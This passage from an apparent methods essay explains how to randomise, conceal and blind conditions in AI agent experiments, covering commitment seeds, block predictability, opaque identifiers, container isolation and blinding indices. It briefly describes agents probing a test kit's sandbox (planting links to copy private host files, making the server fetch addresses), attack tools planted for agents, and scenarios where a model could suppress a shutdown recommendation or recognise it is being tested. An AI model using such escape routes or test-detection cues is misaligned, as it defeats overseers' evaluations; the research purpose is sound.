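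A beacon shifts some trust to its operator, who could predict or influence the numbers, as could an intruder on the operator's machine. According to *Improvements to time bracketed authentication*, an operator can't, even in principle, convince outsiders that it couldn't predict the numbers. The operator can publish the hash of each number before the number itself, which prevents a late change but not early knowledge. *Traceable random numbers from a nonlocal quantum advantage* (2024) describes a beacon that mixes in pulses from other chains, including one that draws on a separate service called DRAND, so a single source has less control over the result. In a study of one sentence in an agent's instructions, tampering by NIST staff is unlikely, because the person with a motive to influence the assignment is the researcher.

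The more practical drawback is that a pulse is public. Once it appears, an operator who has the published code can compute the whole schedule, and so can an agent with web access. The researcher can avoid this by combining the pulse with a secret whose hash she published beforehand:

$$\text{seed}=\text{SHA-256}(\text{secret}\,\|\,\text{pulse})$$

She chose the secret before the pulse existed, so she couldn't have picked it to get a particular schedule. Nobody else, including the beacon's operators, can compute the seed until she releases the secret at the end.

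Cryptographic commitment can't prove that a researcher sealed only one plan. A timestamp shows only that a document existed by a certain time. A researcher could seal twenty plans, each tied to a different pulse, and later reveal the one whose schedule or results she liked. A public registry that lists every attempt under the study's name makes this harder.

### SPECFORM

The most elaborate use of these methods in a small AI study is SPECFORM. Panossian (2026), in *Does the way we write a theory change the program*, asked whether the layout of a text affects how consistently language models turn it into a program. The texts were five short accounts based on psychological theories, for example of how people trace a memory to its source. Each account had one version in connected prose and another that presented the same statements as labelled instructions for what to hold fixed, what to change,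 and in which direction the result should move. If the labelled version leaves less room for interpretation, two models should build programs from it that behave more alike.

The study had 16 blocks of two slots, one for each layout. In each slot, two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-4.1, each translated all five accounts once, which made ten calls per slot and 320 in total. The only random choice in each block was a single bit that decided which slot got which layout. The effective sample size was therefore 16, not 320, as Panossian repeatedly points out.

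Panossian sealed the complete plan and software at 17:33 UTC on August 7, 2026. The seal named a NIST pulse due almost two hours later. A commercial timestamp service signed the seal, and three public calendar services recorded it for later entry in the Bitcoin ledger. The pulse appeared at 19:28. The software fetched it once, checked its signature and its link to the previous pulse, and computed

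$$\text{digest}=\text{SHA-256}(\text{label}\,\|\,\text{seal}\,\|\,\text{pulse})$$

where the label is a fixed piece of text and the seal enters as its own hash. The first 16 bits of the digest assigned the layouts in the 16 blocks. The other 240 generated opaque identifiers, the order of the accounts, the running order and some technical codes. Because the seal was part of the calculation, altering one character of the plan afterwards would have produced a different assignment. The rules allowed no second pulse and no redraw, and a failed check would have stopped the study.

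All 320 calls finished within about eight minutes and returned valid programs. A fixed evaluator then changed the programs' inputs and recorded how their outputs moved, without any model acting as judge. For each block it measured the distance $d$ between the two models' programs for the same account under each layout, and computed

$$M=\frac{2\,(d_{\text{prose}}-d_{\text{labelled}})}{d_{\text{prose}}+d_{\text{labelled}}}$$

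A positive $M$ means the labelled layout brought the models closer together. A second measure was whether each program resembled its counterpart for the same account more than it resembled programs for the other four accounts.

The verdict was "not supported". Panossian had required 27 criteria to hold on two scales, both when one input changed and when two changed together. Of these 108 checks, 19 passed. The second measure stayed between 0.47 and 0.52, which is about chance and well below the required 0.80. With two inputs changing, the average $M$ was 0.52 on the ordinary scale (p = 0.0013) but only 0.07 on a rank-based scale, below the required 0.15. Both scales had to meet the criteria, so this counted as a failure. The study did not test whether its instruments could have detected an effect of the required size, which makes the null result hard to generalise.

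These results came from the fourth seal. On the first attempt, the software crashed on a missing file before the pulse appeared. On the second, the computer went to sleep 29 minutes before the pulse. The third attempt drew its assignment and completed all 320 calls, but a check then showed that the next command couldn't run. Panossian published a timestamped record of each failure and reports that nobody had computed an outcome in any of them.

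A sceptic would ask about the third failure, because the assignment and the models' answers both existed when the attempt ended. The archive contains no results from it, but that doesn't prove that nobody looked at the answers. Panossian concedes that lessons from the abandoned attempts could have shaped the final design, and that the records can't rule out undisclosed model calls made outside the study's software.

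The machinery also caused three runs to time out in the second stage of the analysis, while they were rechecking the timestamps on stored files. Panossian had to repeat them, and as a result the study failed one of its own validity rules. Most small studies can get the main benefit with just a dated public plan, one named pulse, and a list of every attempt.

### How guessable a block is

Committing to a seed protects the draw, but in a balanced block the early assignments still reveal something about the later ones, whatever the seed. Someone who knows the conditions of the finished trials can guess the next one by picking the condition that has appeared less often so far, or by tossing a coin if the two are tied.

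In a block of two, the first guess is right half the time and the second always, so the average is 75 percent. A block of four takes a little more work:

- Before the first trial, the guess is right with probability 1/2.
- Before the second, three labels remain, and two of them are of the condition not yet used. The guess is right with probability 2/3.
- Before the third, the first two trials matched with probability 1/3, and the guess is then certain. Otherwise the conditions are level and the guess is a coin toss. Together these give 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/2) = 2/3.
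- Before the fourth, only one label is left, and the guess is certain.

The average of the four is 17/24, or 71 percent. In the test-file study, this strategy would correctly predict 17 of the 24 assignments on average, compared with 12 by tossing a coin each time. For a block of $2m$ trials, the share of correct guesses is

$$\frac12+\frac{1}{2m}\left(\frac{2^{2m-1}}{\binom{2m}{m}}-\frac12\right)$$

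This falls slowly as blocks get longer, from 68 percent for blocks of six to 61 percent if all 24 trials form one block.

Kahan, Rehal and Cro (2015), in *Risk of selection bias in randomised trials*, give higher figures. They write that in blocks of four a recruiter can guess the next assignment with 83 percent probability when one group is ahead by one, and with certainty when it is ahead by two. These figures apply only when one group is ahead. One group is ahead by one after the first trial, when the guess is right two-thirds of the time, and after the third, when it is always right. The average of 2/3 and 1 is 83 percent. One group can be ahead by two only after the second trial, and the remaining two trials must then both go to the other group. The average over all four guesses, including those made when the groups are level, is again 71 percent.

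How much damage can a guesser do? Take again the operator who restarts the machine only before trials with the sentence, but who now has to guess which those are. Say a restart lowers the chance of a test edit by $d$ points. If she guesses right with probability $g$, trials with the sentence get a restart with probability $g$ and the others with probability $1-g$. The false effect is therefore

$$(2g-1)\,d$$

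With $d$ = 12 points and blocks of four, that is 5 points. If she could read the schedule, it would be the full 12.

### The dispute over remedies

Clinical researchers take predictable assignment seriously because some recruiters try to guess the next allocation. Kahan and colleagues cite a survey in which 16 percent of investigators admitted tracking earlier allocations to predict the next one. A doctor who expects the next patient to get the new treatment can hold back a very sick patient or bring forward a healthier one.

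Efird suggests varying the block size at random, for instance among 4, 8 and 12, and hiding the sizes from the investigator, who then can't be sure when a block is about to end. But by Efird's own account, this helps only with assignments the investigator could otherwise have known for certain, not with those where one condition is merely more likely. The guessing strategy described above needs only a running count of the conditions, not the block size, because every block ends with equal numbers of each condition. It is right 66 percent of the time when blocks of 4, 8 and 12 are used in equal numbers, compared with 67 percent for fixed blocks of 8, the average of those sizes.

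Kahan and colleagues agree that random or large blocks help too little. They recommend plain coin flips (simple randomisation) where possible, because past flips don't help anyone predict the next one. They reviewed 152 clinical trials without full blinding that were published in four leading medical journals in 2010. Only 4 reported using simple randomisation, while at least 72 used permuted blocks, the type discussed here. Kahan and colleagues argue that an unequal split loses little statistical power provided the sample isn't too small, and that the analysis can adjust for differences between hospitals.

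Berger argues that coin flips leave a clinical trial exposed to drift and that permuted blocks are too easy to predict. He rejects both, and calls the use of permuted blocks "indefensible". He prefers procedures that limit only the running imbalance between the groups. The simplest, the big stick design, tosses a fair coin until one group is ahead by a set limit, then forces the next assignment to the other group. Chen's procedure also sets a limit, but uses a biased coin that favours the group that is behind. The maximal procedure lists every sequence that stays within the limit and picks one at random.

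*A roadmap to using randomization in clinical trials* compares the big stick with permuted blocks that allow the same imbalance. With a limit of two, which corresponds to blocks of four, the best guessing strategy beats a coin by 12.5 percentage points against the big stick and by 20.8 against the blocks. With a limit of three, the figures are 8.3 and 18.3. The table applies these rates to the operator whose restarts lower the edit rate by 12 points:

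| How the study orders its conditions | Correct guesses | False effect |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | 50% | 0 points |
| Big stick, limit of three | about 58% | about 2 points |
| One block of 24 | 61% | 2.6 points |
| Big stick, limit of two | about 62% | about 3 points |
| Random blocks of 4, 8 and 12 | 66% | 3.9 points |
| Blocks of six | 68% | 4.4 points |
| Blocks of four | 71% | 5 points |
| Blocks of two | 75% | 6 points |

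Berger is right that procedures that limit imbalance work better than permuted blocks when the only concern is drift over time. In an AI study, though, each block is usually also a task, and results vary more between tasks than between hours. If the experimenter applied the big stick procedure with a limit of two separately to each task's four trials, half the tasks on average would split three to one, and the test-file study would lose much of the precision that blocking by task provides. Berger also recommends these procedures only for two groups of equal size and leaves extensions to future work, while many AI studies compare three or more conditions.

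CONSORT is the reporting standard for randomised clinical trials. In *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025) ask researchers to report who generated the sequence and how, any restrictions, such as blocking, including the block size, how they concealed the sequence, and whether the people who enrolled or assigned participants had access to it. Ideally, whoever generates the sequence takes no part in assigning participants. If that is impossible, the team should lock the sequence away even from the person who generated it.

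### When predictability matters in an AI study

If a script runs a fixed schedule from top to bottom, the dispute hardly matters. A doctor can choose among patients who differ in health, but the four trials in a block start from the same task and the same clean files, so choosing among them would give no advantage. Efird similarly argues that in clinical trials, selection bias disappears and random block sizes are unnecessary when researchers randomise a whole block of participants at once instead of one by one as they arrive. For a scripted schedule, ordinary blocks of four are better because they keep each task balanced.

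The risk returns when a person decides between trials what to run next, restart, stop or repeat, because a correct guess about the next assignment can influence each decision. This can happen even when the person is acting in good faith. Someone who has just watched two trials without the sentence knows that the next one will include it and may take more care over that trial.

The best remedy is to remove the decision by having the script restart the machine before every trial and apply a written rule for faults. Where a person still has to decide, she shouldn't know the conditions of the finished trials. Kahan and colleagues note that blinding recruiters to past allocations eliminates the risk as long as they stay blinded. In the test-file study, an operator who reads transcripts wouldn't stay blinded, because the sentence appears in the instructions. She should see only whether each trial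 is running, finished or stopped. A researcher who works alone can follow the CONSORT advice by letting the script draw the schedule and store it encrypted without displaying it.

If none of this is possible, less predictable orders are worth using even though they balance the conditions less well. The researcher should also check afterwards for signs of guessing. Berger recommends the Berger–Exner test, which compares patients whose treatment someone could have anticipated with those who received the same treatment by chance. An AI study can do something similar by using its log to compute how likely the sentence was on each trial, given the earlier assignments in the block. If restarts or repeats cluster before trials where the sentence was likely, the operator was probably anticipating the schedule. With 24 trials, the check will catch only a strong pattern.

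## Keeping condition labels from the system under test

Even if a researcher hides the schedule from the operator, the agent may still find it, because it lists folders, reads settings and opens old files as part of its ordinary work. In the test-file study, the treatment is one sentence in the instructions, which twelve of the 24 trials must receive. The agent doesn't need the researcher's label for the condition, such as "control" or "no_edit_rule", in any trial. If it finds the label anyway, the study measures the combined effect of the sentence and the label.

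The resulting error can go in either direction. A folder name like "control_no_edit_rule_07" makes the two conditions more alike because it hints at the rule to agents that never received the sentence. An agent that has the sentence and also finds the word "treatment" may suspect that someone is counting edits, and that suspicion makes the conditions less alike.

A single fact can change what an agent does. *ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 200 pairs of coding tasks that differ in one fact to test whether agents take precautions that the fact makes unnecessary. In one pair, the instructions either include or omit the sentence "I will add the tests myself." GPT-5.6 Luna fixed the bug in both versions but wrote a new test only when the sentence was missing. Across 9,600 runs with eight models, agents took the precaution in 24.2 percent of runs with the fact and 48.4 percent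 of runs without it.

They responded most to facts in the instructions. In the two types of task that mostly kept the fact in the project's files, the rate fell by only 9.0 and 0.9 points, compared with 52.1 and 34.7 in the other two. The types differed in other ways too, but a label in a file probably does less harm than one in the prompt. It still does some harm, since the 9-point fall was too large to attribute to chance.

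### Where an agent can meet a label

The sandbox is the closed environment, usually a container, in which the agent runs its commands. A condition can show up there in many ways:

| Route | How it gives the condition away | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Folder and file names | The agent sees them whenever it lists a directory | Use one path, such as `/work`, in every trial |
| Container and branch names | The command prompt shows the host name, and `git status` prints the branch | Use one host name and one branch name |
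| Environment variables | One command prints them all, including those meant for the launcher | Pass a short fixed list |
| Configuration and log files | A settings file contains `condition: with_rule`, or a log describes earlier trials | Keep both outside the sandbox |
| Served model name | The surrounding software may behave differently for different names | Use the same name in both conditions |
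| Order of tools or files | Models favour some positions in a list | Use the same orders in both conditions |
| Timestamps | The instruction file is newer than the rest only where someone added the sentence | Build both versions alike and give all files one date |
| Leftovers and memory | Notes, caches or saved conversations survive from earlier trials | Start from a clean copy with memory switched off |

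The instructions can also reveal the condition. If a template places the sentence under the heading "Additional rules", the version without the sentence needs to omit the heading too. Otherwise twelve agents will see an empty heading, which may indicate that text was left out.

Project history can also reveal condition labels, and it is easy to overlook. Coding tasks usually come with a repository, a project folder in which the program Git stores past versions. If a researcher prepares one condition with a commit (a saved change) called "add no-edit rule", the agent could find the label there. In SWE-bench, agents could use the project history to look up the fix they were supposed to write. NIST mentions that published transcripts later allowed outsiders to assess how much this loophole had affected the leaderboard.

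Even a neutrally named commit can reveal the condition if only one condition has it. When the fact in a ParanoiaEval pair was part of the repository, Luo and colleagues removed or reversed it with an extra commit in one of the two versions. An agent that read the history could have found a fresh commit only in that version. Adding a harmless commit with the same date to the other version would remove this difference.

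### Making an opaque identifier

A constant name is the best choice wherever one will do, because it carries no information at all. Some things still need a different name for each trial, such as the folder that collects the results. For these the researcher can draw a random string or compute one with HMAC, a hash that mixes a secret key into its input. For trial number $i$ and key $k$:

$$\text{identifier}_i=\text{first 8 hexadecimal digits of HMAC-SHA256}(k,i)$$

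Nobody without the key can compute an HMAC identifier or work backwards from it to the trial number. The key can come from the study's long secret, as the other seeds do. The researcher can regenerate all the identifiers from the key, whereas random strings would have to be stored in a table.

Eight hexadecimal digits allow 16⁸, or about 4.3 billion, identifiers. Among 24 trials there are 276 pairs that could clash, so the probability of a duplicate is about

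$$\binom{24}{2}\Big/16^8=\frac{276}{4{,}294{,}967{,}296}\approx 6.4\times10^{-8}$$

or 6 in 100 million. With 9,600 runs, as in ParanoiaEval, it would be about 1 percent, so a large study should use more digits or check for duplicates.

Three simpler schemes fail:

- "control-07" states the condition outright.
- A plain hash of "control-07" looks random, but anyone can compute it. An agent with a command line can hash all 48 names from "control-01" to "treatment-24" in a fraction of a second and see which one matches. Cutting the hash to eight digits doesn't prevent this.
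- Consecutive numbers reveal the position in the block. Number 12 is the last trial of the third block, so anyone who knows the conditions of trials 9 to 11 also knows the condition of trial 12.

The HMAC input should include the trial number but not the condition, so that a leaked key would reveal the running order but not the assignment. A trial that the script repeats after a fault needs a new identifier, made for instance from "7, second attempt", because a suffix such as "-retry" would show the agent and the grader that something went wrong. Starting each identifier with a letter also helps, because a spreadsheet will garble 4821e037 by reading it as a number in scientific notation but will leave t-4821e037 unchanged.

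The table that links identifiers to conditions stays outside the sandbox, on the machine that holds the seed.

### Names and orders that matter without being read

An opaque name prevents an agent from reading its condition, but names and orders can also affect a trial mechanically. The best evidence comes from *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (Bounite and Iklassov, 2026), which studied Agent Security Bench, a set of 400 cases in which an agent has two harmless tools and one planted by an attacker. The attack succeeds if the agent calls the planted tool and gets the result the attacker wanted.

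The benchmark's software collects the tool names in a Python set, which has no fixed order. Their order depends on the hash seed, a number Python normally picks anew each time a program starts. With the same hash seed on the same server, all seven open-weight agents gave identical results on every case. Changing the seed changed up to 17 percent of one agent's results, but its overall attack success rate moved by at most 5 points because most of the changes cancelled out.

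Bounite and Iklassov traced this to the order of the tools. They made 20,770 comparisons, each of one case under two hash seeds. The result changed in 1,313 of the 15,331 comparisons where the tools came out in a different order, and in none of the 5,439 where the order happened to be the same.

Sorting the tools by name makes the order stable but introduces a bias. The attack tools have names like DiagnosisManipulation, while the harmless ones use lower-case words joined by underscores. Computers usually sort capitals first, so the attack tool comes first in every list. For Llama-3.1-8B, attacks succeeded in 193 of 400 cases with sorted tools and 118 with the order reversed, a difference of 18.8 percentage points. The difference was at least 6.5 points for two other agents and at most 2.5 for the remaining four.

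If a researcher runs each of two conditions in its own Python process, each condition has its own hash seed and its own tool orders, and the comparison mixes their effects with the treatment's. Bounite and Iklassov tested a defence that repeats the user's task after every tool result. It lowered attack success by 4.5 points with one hash seed and 1.8 with another, but the hash seed alone could make two undefended runs differ by 5 points.

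Their framework, TARE, includes a worst-case test for such comparisons. Let $I_A$ and $I_B$ be the shares of results that change in the defended and undefended runs when only the hash seed changes. One changed result shifts a success rate by one case, so the difference $\Delta$ between the two rates can shift by at most

$$I_A+I_B$$

In the example, 44 defended and 59 undefended results changed, so the limit is (44 + 59)/400, or 25.8 points. TARE therefore doesn't attribute the drop to the defence. The limit is calculated as if every change went against the defence. That makes sense if somebody might have picked a convenient seed, but it is far too strict for a researcher who draws the orders at random and can average over them.

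In that situation, TARE sorts the tools by an HMAC of each tool's description, using a secret key and shuffling them differently for each case. Neither the hash seed nor the attackers' naming habits can then influence the order. With this ordering, a new hash seed changed no result for any of the seven agents. Averaged over several keys, attack success for Llama-3.1-8B was 38.1 percent, between the 29.5 and 48.2 percent measured with the two sorted orders.

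The same keys can serve both conditions. In the test-file study, the script would draw two tool orders for each block and use each order once with the sentence and once without. This matters more in small studies. If two random orders give different results on a share $\bar I$ of cases, the choice of order adds a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\bar I}{2n}}$$

to a rate measured on $n$ cases, provided the cases vary independently and the server adds no variation of its own. For Llama-3.1-8B, $\bar I$ was 13.6 percent. The standard deviation is then 1.3 points with 400 cases but 7.5 points with twelve, and about 11 points for the difference between two groups of twelve. Matched orders remove most of this noise unless the sentence works better with some orders than with others.

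The server can affect results as much as the order can. When Bounite and Iklassov started two copies of a model server with identical settings and the same hash seed, up to 116 of 397 results differed. Both conditions should therefore use the same running copy of the server.

A model's name can even alter the text that reaches the model. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (Nguyen, 2026) describes drydock-eval, a kit for testing small coding agents. In the kit's first version, the local server offered the model under a name containing "gemma4". The agent software checked for that string and, if it was present, sent the results of tool calls under a different role, the tag that marks a message's type. A researcher who served the same model as "gemma4-rule" in one condition and "baseline" in the other would unknowingly give the two conditions different message formats.

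It is less clear whether this would have changed the outcome. Nguyen's first local set-up solved 3 and 5 of 24 tasks, compared with 4 and 4 on the hosted system it was meant to copy. A later experiment with 4,620 runs tested the role and three other prompt differences separately. The altered role affected at least 85 percent of the requests in its runs, but Nguyen detected no effect of any of the four differences on the share of tasks solved. The confidence intervals, adjusted for testing four differences, still included losses of up to 5.1 percentage points and gains of up to 3.5. This is reassuring for this model and these tasks, though the differences may still affect how often the model cheats.

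### Isolating each trial

Agent software often automatically loads instructions from the machine it runs on. A Microsoft article for developers (2026) describes two colleagues who run the same evaluation and get different scores because of environmental factors that neither has noticed. A personal file containing a rule never to change tests would ruin the test-file study, because all 24 trials would then have the rule.

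In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) measured how much a one-sentence memory changes which sources models cite. In 3,000 trials, six models answered questions about the 2026 US midterm elections using a fixed set of search results. In some trials, the model had a stored memory such as "The user likes to read" followed by a publisher's name. This raised the share of answers that cited the publisher among their first three sources by 33 to 39 percentage points. A memory about a houseplant on the user's desk had no detectable effect, so the effect depended on the memory's content, not merely its presence.

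Hagar ran these trials with TRACE, a framework built on the open-source agent software Pi. Pi normally searches its machine for project instructions, skills and extensions. TRACE turns this search off and records what each session loaded. Each trial has its own process and a fresh temporary workspace, and the agent can't see the part of the software that logs its activity. The log contains the complete request sent to the model, so a researcher can check what the agent received in each condition. Hagar also shuffled the search results between repetitions, but used the same order for each trial with a memory and its paired trial without one.

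Luo and colleagues took similar steps for coding agents. They deleted instruction files for particular coding assistants from the repositories and installed all required packages in advance. Every run started in a fresh container with its own configuration directory, so conversations and cached material couldn't carry over. The agent could change anything in the project but had no access to the solution, the final tests, the grading materials, the other version of the task or files from other runs. It could use the network only to reach the model provider.

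A container can still leak through whatever it shares with the host machine. Nguyen's kit went through seven designs, and AI agents that had not built it attacked each one. The first three designs passed all their scripted escape tests (52, 60 and 98 respectively) but had nine serious weaknesses between them, none of which involved breaking out of the container itself. In one, an agent could plant a link that made the host copy a private file. In another, the model server would fetch web addresses that an agent put in its requests. The attackers found no serious weakness in the final design, which passed 200 scripted tests.

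When the test-file study collects its outcomes, the program that compares the test files should therefore treat everything in the agent's folder as untrusted. It should ignore links, avoid running any of the agent's code on the host, and run in a separate clean container.

### Interference between trials

Isolation also guards against interference, where one trial affects the outcome of another. With interference, a trial might have a different outcome for each of the 46,656 possible assignments, instead of one with the sentence and one without. "The effect of the sentence" would then no longer have a single meaning.

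Leftover files usually make an effect look smaller. Say the agent edits the tests in 60 percent of trials without the sentence and 20 percent with it. An agent that has the sentence writes "do not touch test.py" in a notes file, and the file survives. If a quarter of the trials without the sentence find such a note and behave as if they had received the rule, their rate falls to

$$0.75\times 60+0.25\times 20=50\text{ percent}$$

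and the study reports an effect of 30 points instead of 40. Random order doesn't cure this. It only changes which trials come after a note.

Trials that run side by side also share the model server, which can slow them down a lot. Nguyen measured this using a version of Gemma with 31 billion parameters and agents with fairly long conversations. One agent alone received 36.3 tokens (pieces of words) per second. With eight running at once, each received 9.2, probably because the server ran out of memory for their conversations. A study that can't run one trial at a time should keep the same number running throughout, with both conditions equally represented.

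Agents may also find channels that nobody planned, such as a shared package store, a common temporary folder or a public website. Researchers can remove most of these by blocking network access to everything except the model provider and deleting each container before the next trial starts.

### Replacing real names inside the task

While opaque identifiers hide names that the researcher invented, a different technique hides real names that a model may remember from training. *Epistemic Blinding* (Cuccarese, 2026) replaces each entity's name with the same code wherever it appears and shuffles the rows of data. It then gives the coded and uncoded versions to the model in separate new sessions and compares the answers.

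In one test, Claude was told to use only the table provided to rank the 20 most promising drug targets among 100 genes linked to a type of colorectal cancer. When the table showed real names, Claude ranked the well-known cancer gene KRAS first and cited drugs against it that the table didn't mention. When KRAS was labeled "Gene_088", Claude ranked it fifth. Across four cancers, replacing names with codes changed an average of 16 percent of each top-20 list, though targets of approved drugs appeared equally often in both versions. In a similar ranking of large US companies, an average of 7 of the top 20 changed.

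The cancer figure is uncertain because Cuccarese ran each prompt only once, so some of the 16 percent may be ordinary variation between runs. The company ranking is somewhat stronger evidence because he repeated it with five different shuffles, and some companies moved the same way in most of them. Both tests used only Claude, and he doesn't claim that the coded answers were better. Coding a gene's name can also hide useful facts, such as the existence of drugs against KRAS.

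Coding names helps a comparison between conditions most when the names differ between those conditions. A researcher who asks whether agents trust a report more when it has stronger evidence shouldn't attribute one version to a famous university and the other to an unknown one. The test-file study doesn't have this problem, because the same projects appear in both conditions. Coding the project names might stop the agent from recognising a public benchmark and recalling its solution, but that would change which tasks the result applies to, not remove a bias between conditions.

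Codes can also damage the task. Cuccarese notes that chemical names describe a molecule's structure and that the ending "-mab" marks a drug as a monoclonal antibody. In software, an agent can infer what a function should do from a name like `parse_date`. Renaming it `f_017` would make the task harder, and an agent that can't find an honest solution may be more likely to edit the tests. The test file has to keep its name in any case, since the sentence refers to it.

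Codes also don't always hide an identity. A mutation rate of 42 percent in colorectal cancer points to KRAS even when the gene's name is coded, and market value and sector together identify many of the largest companies. Cuccarese suggests rescaling such figures, grouping them into ranges or dropping them, but any of these may discard information the task needs. In the test-file study, it is safest to code only names the agent doesn't need, such as the project's title, and to use the same codes in all four trials of a block.

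## Testing whether the system can still tell the conditions apart

Even if every trial has an opaque identifier and a clean start, the experimenter may still have missed a leak. Three checks help to find it, listed here from least to most demanding: comparing the inputs under each condition, searching the transcripts, and having a separate model guess which condition each trial had. The comparison needs only a few pilot trials, so the experimenter can make it before the study starts, when fixing a fault takes almost no work.

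### Comparing what the system received

Hopewell and colleagues ask researchers who run clinical trials to describe how similar they made the treatments in appearance, smell and taste. An AI study can be more exact, because a program can compare two texts character by character.

The experimenter first needs a full record of what reached the model. A proxy, a program between the agent software and the model service, can save every request. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used one to inspect the requests Claude Code sends, so that they could build a realistic imitation of Claude Code.

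For the test-file study, the experimenter takes two pilot trials of the same task, one with the sentence and one without, and compares their first requests, including the instructions, tool descriptions and settings such as temperature. The experimenter also compares the starting files.

Later requests contain the agent's own commands, so they differ even between trials of the same condition. The experimenter can avoid this by replacing the model with a script that gives the same commands under both conditions, such as listing the folder, printing the environment variables, reading the project history and running the tests. Any difference in the replies then comes from the environment. Running the script twice under each condition shows which differences occur even when the condition stays the same.

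Every difference needs an explanation, however small it is:

| Difference | Explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The sentence about test files | It is the treatment | Keep it |
| An empty line in the version without the sentence | The template left a gap | Remove it |
| The trial identifier | It is new in every trial and unrelated to the condition | Keep it |
| The time of day in a log | It differs between all trials | Keep it, since the order is random |
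| A counter shows slightly less room left in the conversation | The sentence takes up space | Hide the counter, or report the difference |

### Searching the transcripts

The script checks only what its commands reach, and an agent may look elsewhere. After the trials, the experimenter should search the complete transcripts, including the output of every tool, for condition names, branch names, folders on the launching machine and the identifiers of other trials. An identifier from another trial means something carried over between trials. Words like "control" and "treatment" will also appear for unrelated reasons, so someone has to read the matches.

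Finding talk of experiments is harder, because in a coding study the word "test" appears in almost every transcript. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) used a model for this job. The study placed 23 models in 11 simulated settings, mostly office work, where a model could act against people's intentions, for example by suppressing a message that recommended shutting it down. GPT-5 then read a random subset of the transcripts and judged whether the model under test was convinced that it was in a test or an artificial scenario, had only considered the possibility, or showed no sign of suspicion. GPT-5 had to ignore remarks about testing by other people in the conversation, and references to limits that the instructions had already mentioned.

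It flagged 35 percent of 54,398 transcripts, with rates from 10 to 81 percent depending on the setting. In about 45 percent of the flagged transcripts, the model had only considered the possibility. The flags also needed checking by hand. Järviniemi and colleagues found the flags were mistaken or ambiguous for every model outside the Claude family.

In a small study, a person can read all the hits and count them separately for each condition. Three suspicious remarks in each condition suggest that the task itself is recognisable as part of a study. Six in the trials with the sentence and none in the others suggest that something about the condition revealed the study.

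### Guessing the condition

The check that takes the most work looks for clues nobody thought to search for. The experimenter removes the sentence from the transcripts, along with any quotation of it by the agent, and puts the same neutral marker at that point in all 24 so that a gap doesn't reveal the condition. A separate model then reads one transcript at a time, in random order and in a fresh session, and guesses whether the trial had the sentence. It must also name the passage it relied on.

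Suppose it guesses 17 of the 24 correctly. If each guess were a fair coin flip, the probability of 17 or more correct guesses would be

$$\sum_{k=17}^{24}\binom{24}{k}\Big/2^{24}=\frac{536{,}155}{16{,}777{,}216}\approx 0.03$$

This isn't quite the right comparison, because every block has exactly two trials with the sentence. The exact method holds the 24 guesses fixed, goes through all 46,656 ways of shuffling the condition labels within the blocks, and counts how often the shuffled labels match at least 17 guesses. The answer depends on how the guesses fall within each block:

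| Guesses of "with the sentence" in a block | Possible numbers of correct guesses |
|---|---|
| None or four | Always 2 |
| One or three | 1 or 3, equally likely |
| Two | 0, 2 or 4, with probabilities 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6 |

Say the model guessed "with the sentence" twice in five of the blocks and once in the sixth. Then 3,276 of the 46,656 shuffles give 17 or more correct guesses, so the exact probability is 0.07, over twice the coin-flip figure. When a model splits its guesses evenly within a block, its mistakes come in pairs, which makes very high and very low totals more common. If the model had split its guesses evenly in all six blocks, the total would always be even, and the probability of 18 or more correct would be 0.036.

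A low score doesn't prove there is no leak. If a faint clue let the model guess correctly 60 percent of the time, it would get at least 17 right in only 19 percent of studies (treating the guesses as independent). With a clue good enough for 75 percent, it would do so in 77 percent of studies. Asking the same model to guess again about the same transcripts doesn't solve this problem because it doesn't add trials.

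Showing the model two transcripts of the same task, one from each condition, makes the test more sensitive because differences between tasks no longer affect the comparison. Souly and colleagues showed models pairs like this and asked which transcript came from an evaluation. They randomised the order within each pair and varied the question among eight wordings, so that a preference for the first transcript or for one wording would not determine the result.

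### The blinding index

Clinical researchers turn such guesses into a blinding index. Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang (2025), in *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*, compare the three in use. The Bang index, from 2004, is calculated separately for each treatment group:

$$\text{index}=\frac{\text{correct guesses}-\text{wrong guesses}}{\text{all answers}}$$

If nobody answers "don't know", this is twice the share of correct guesses, minus one. It is 0 for random guessing, 1 if every guess is right and −1 if every guess is wrong. Applied to all 24 trials together, 17 correct guesses give

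$$2\times\frac{17}{24}-1\approx 0.42$$

In the example, the model correctly identified 8 of the 12 trials that included the sentence and 9 of the 12 that did not, which gives separate indices of 0.33 and 0.50.

Researchers often treat values beyond 0.2 or 0.3 in either direction as a sign of failed blinding, but Muñoz Laguna and colleagues call these limits ad hoc and prefer to look at the estimate and its confidence interval. For 17 correct guesses out of 24, the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.70, so the clue could be anything from negligible to very obvious.

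Separate indices can wrongly suggest that blinding failed when a guesser favours one answer. *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* discusses an acupuncture trial in which 33 of 44 patients in the treatment group thought they had received real acupuncture, as did 36 of 45 in the sham group. The Bang index is 0.50 in the first group and −0.60 in the second, although the guesses hardly depended on what the patients had received. Subtracting the sham group's share from the treatment group's corrects for this and gives 0.75 − 0.80 = −0.05. The test-file study has equal groups and no "don't know" answers, so this subtraction gives 0.42, the same as the combined index.

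Allowing "don't know" answers can also change the result. *A mixed methods approach to assess the reliability of a test* reports a surgical trial with 26 participants in which the index was 0.15 in one group and 0.31 in the other. When the researchers replaced the "don't know" answers with forced guesses, the values became 0.38 and 0.08. A model can always be made to choose, so an AI study should ask for a guess every time and, if useful, a confidence level.

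### Correct guesses without a leak

The main weakness of the index is that people may guess correctly because the treatment had an effect. For this reason, *Sham controls in device trials for chronic pain* says that a positive test during or after a trial is not clear evidence of bias. It also mentions a review of 1,599 blinded clinical trials, only 31 of which reported testing the blinding.

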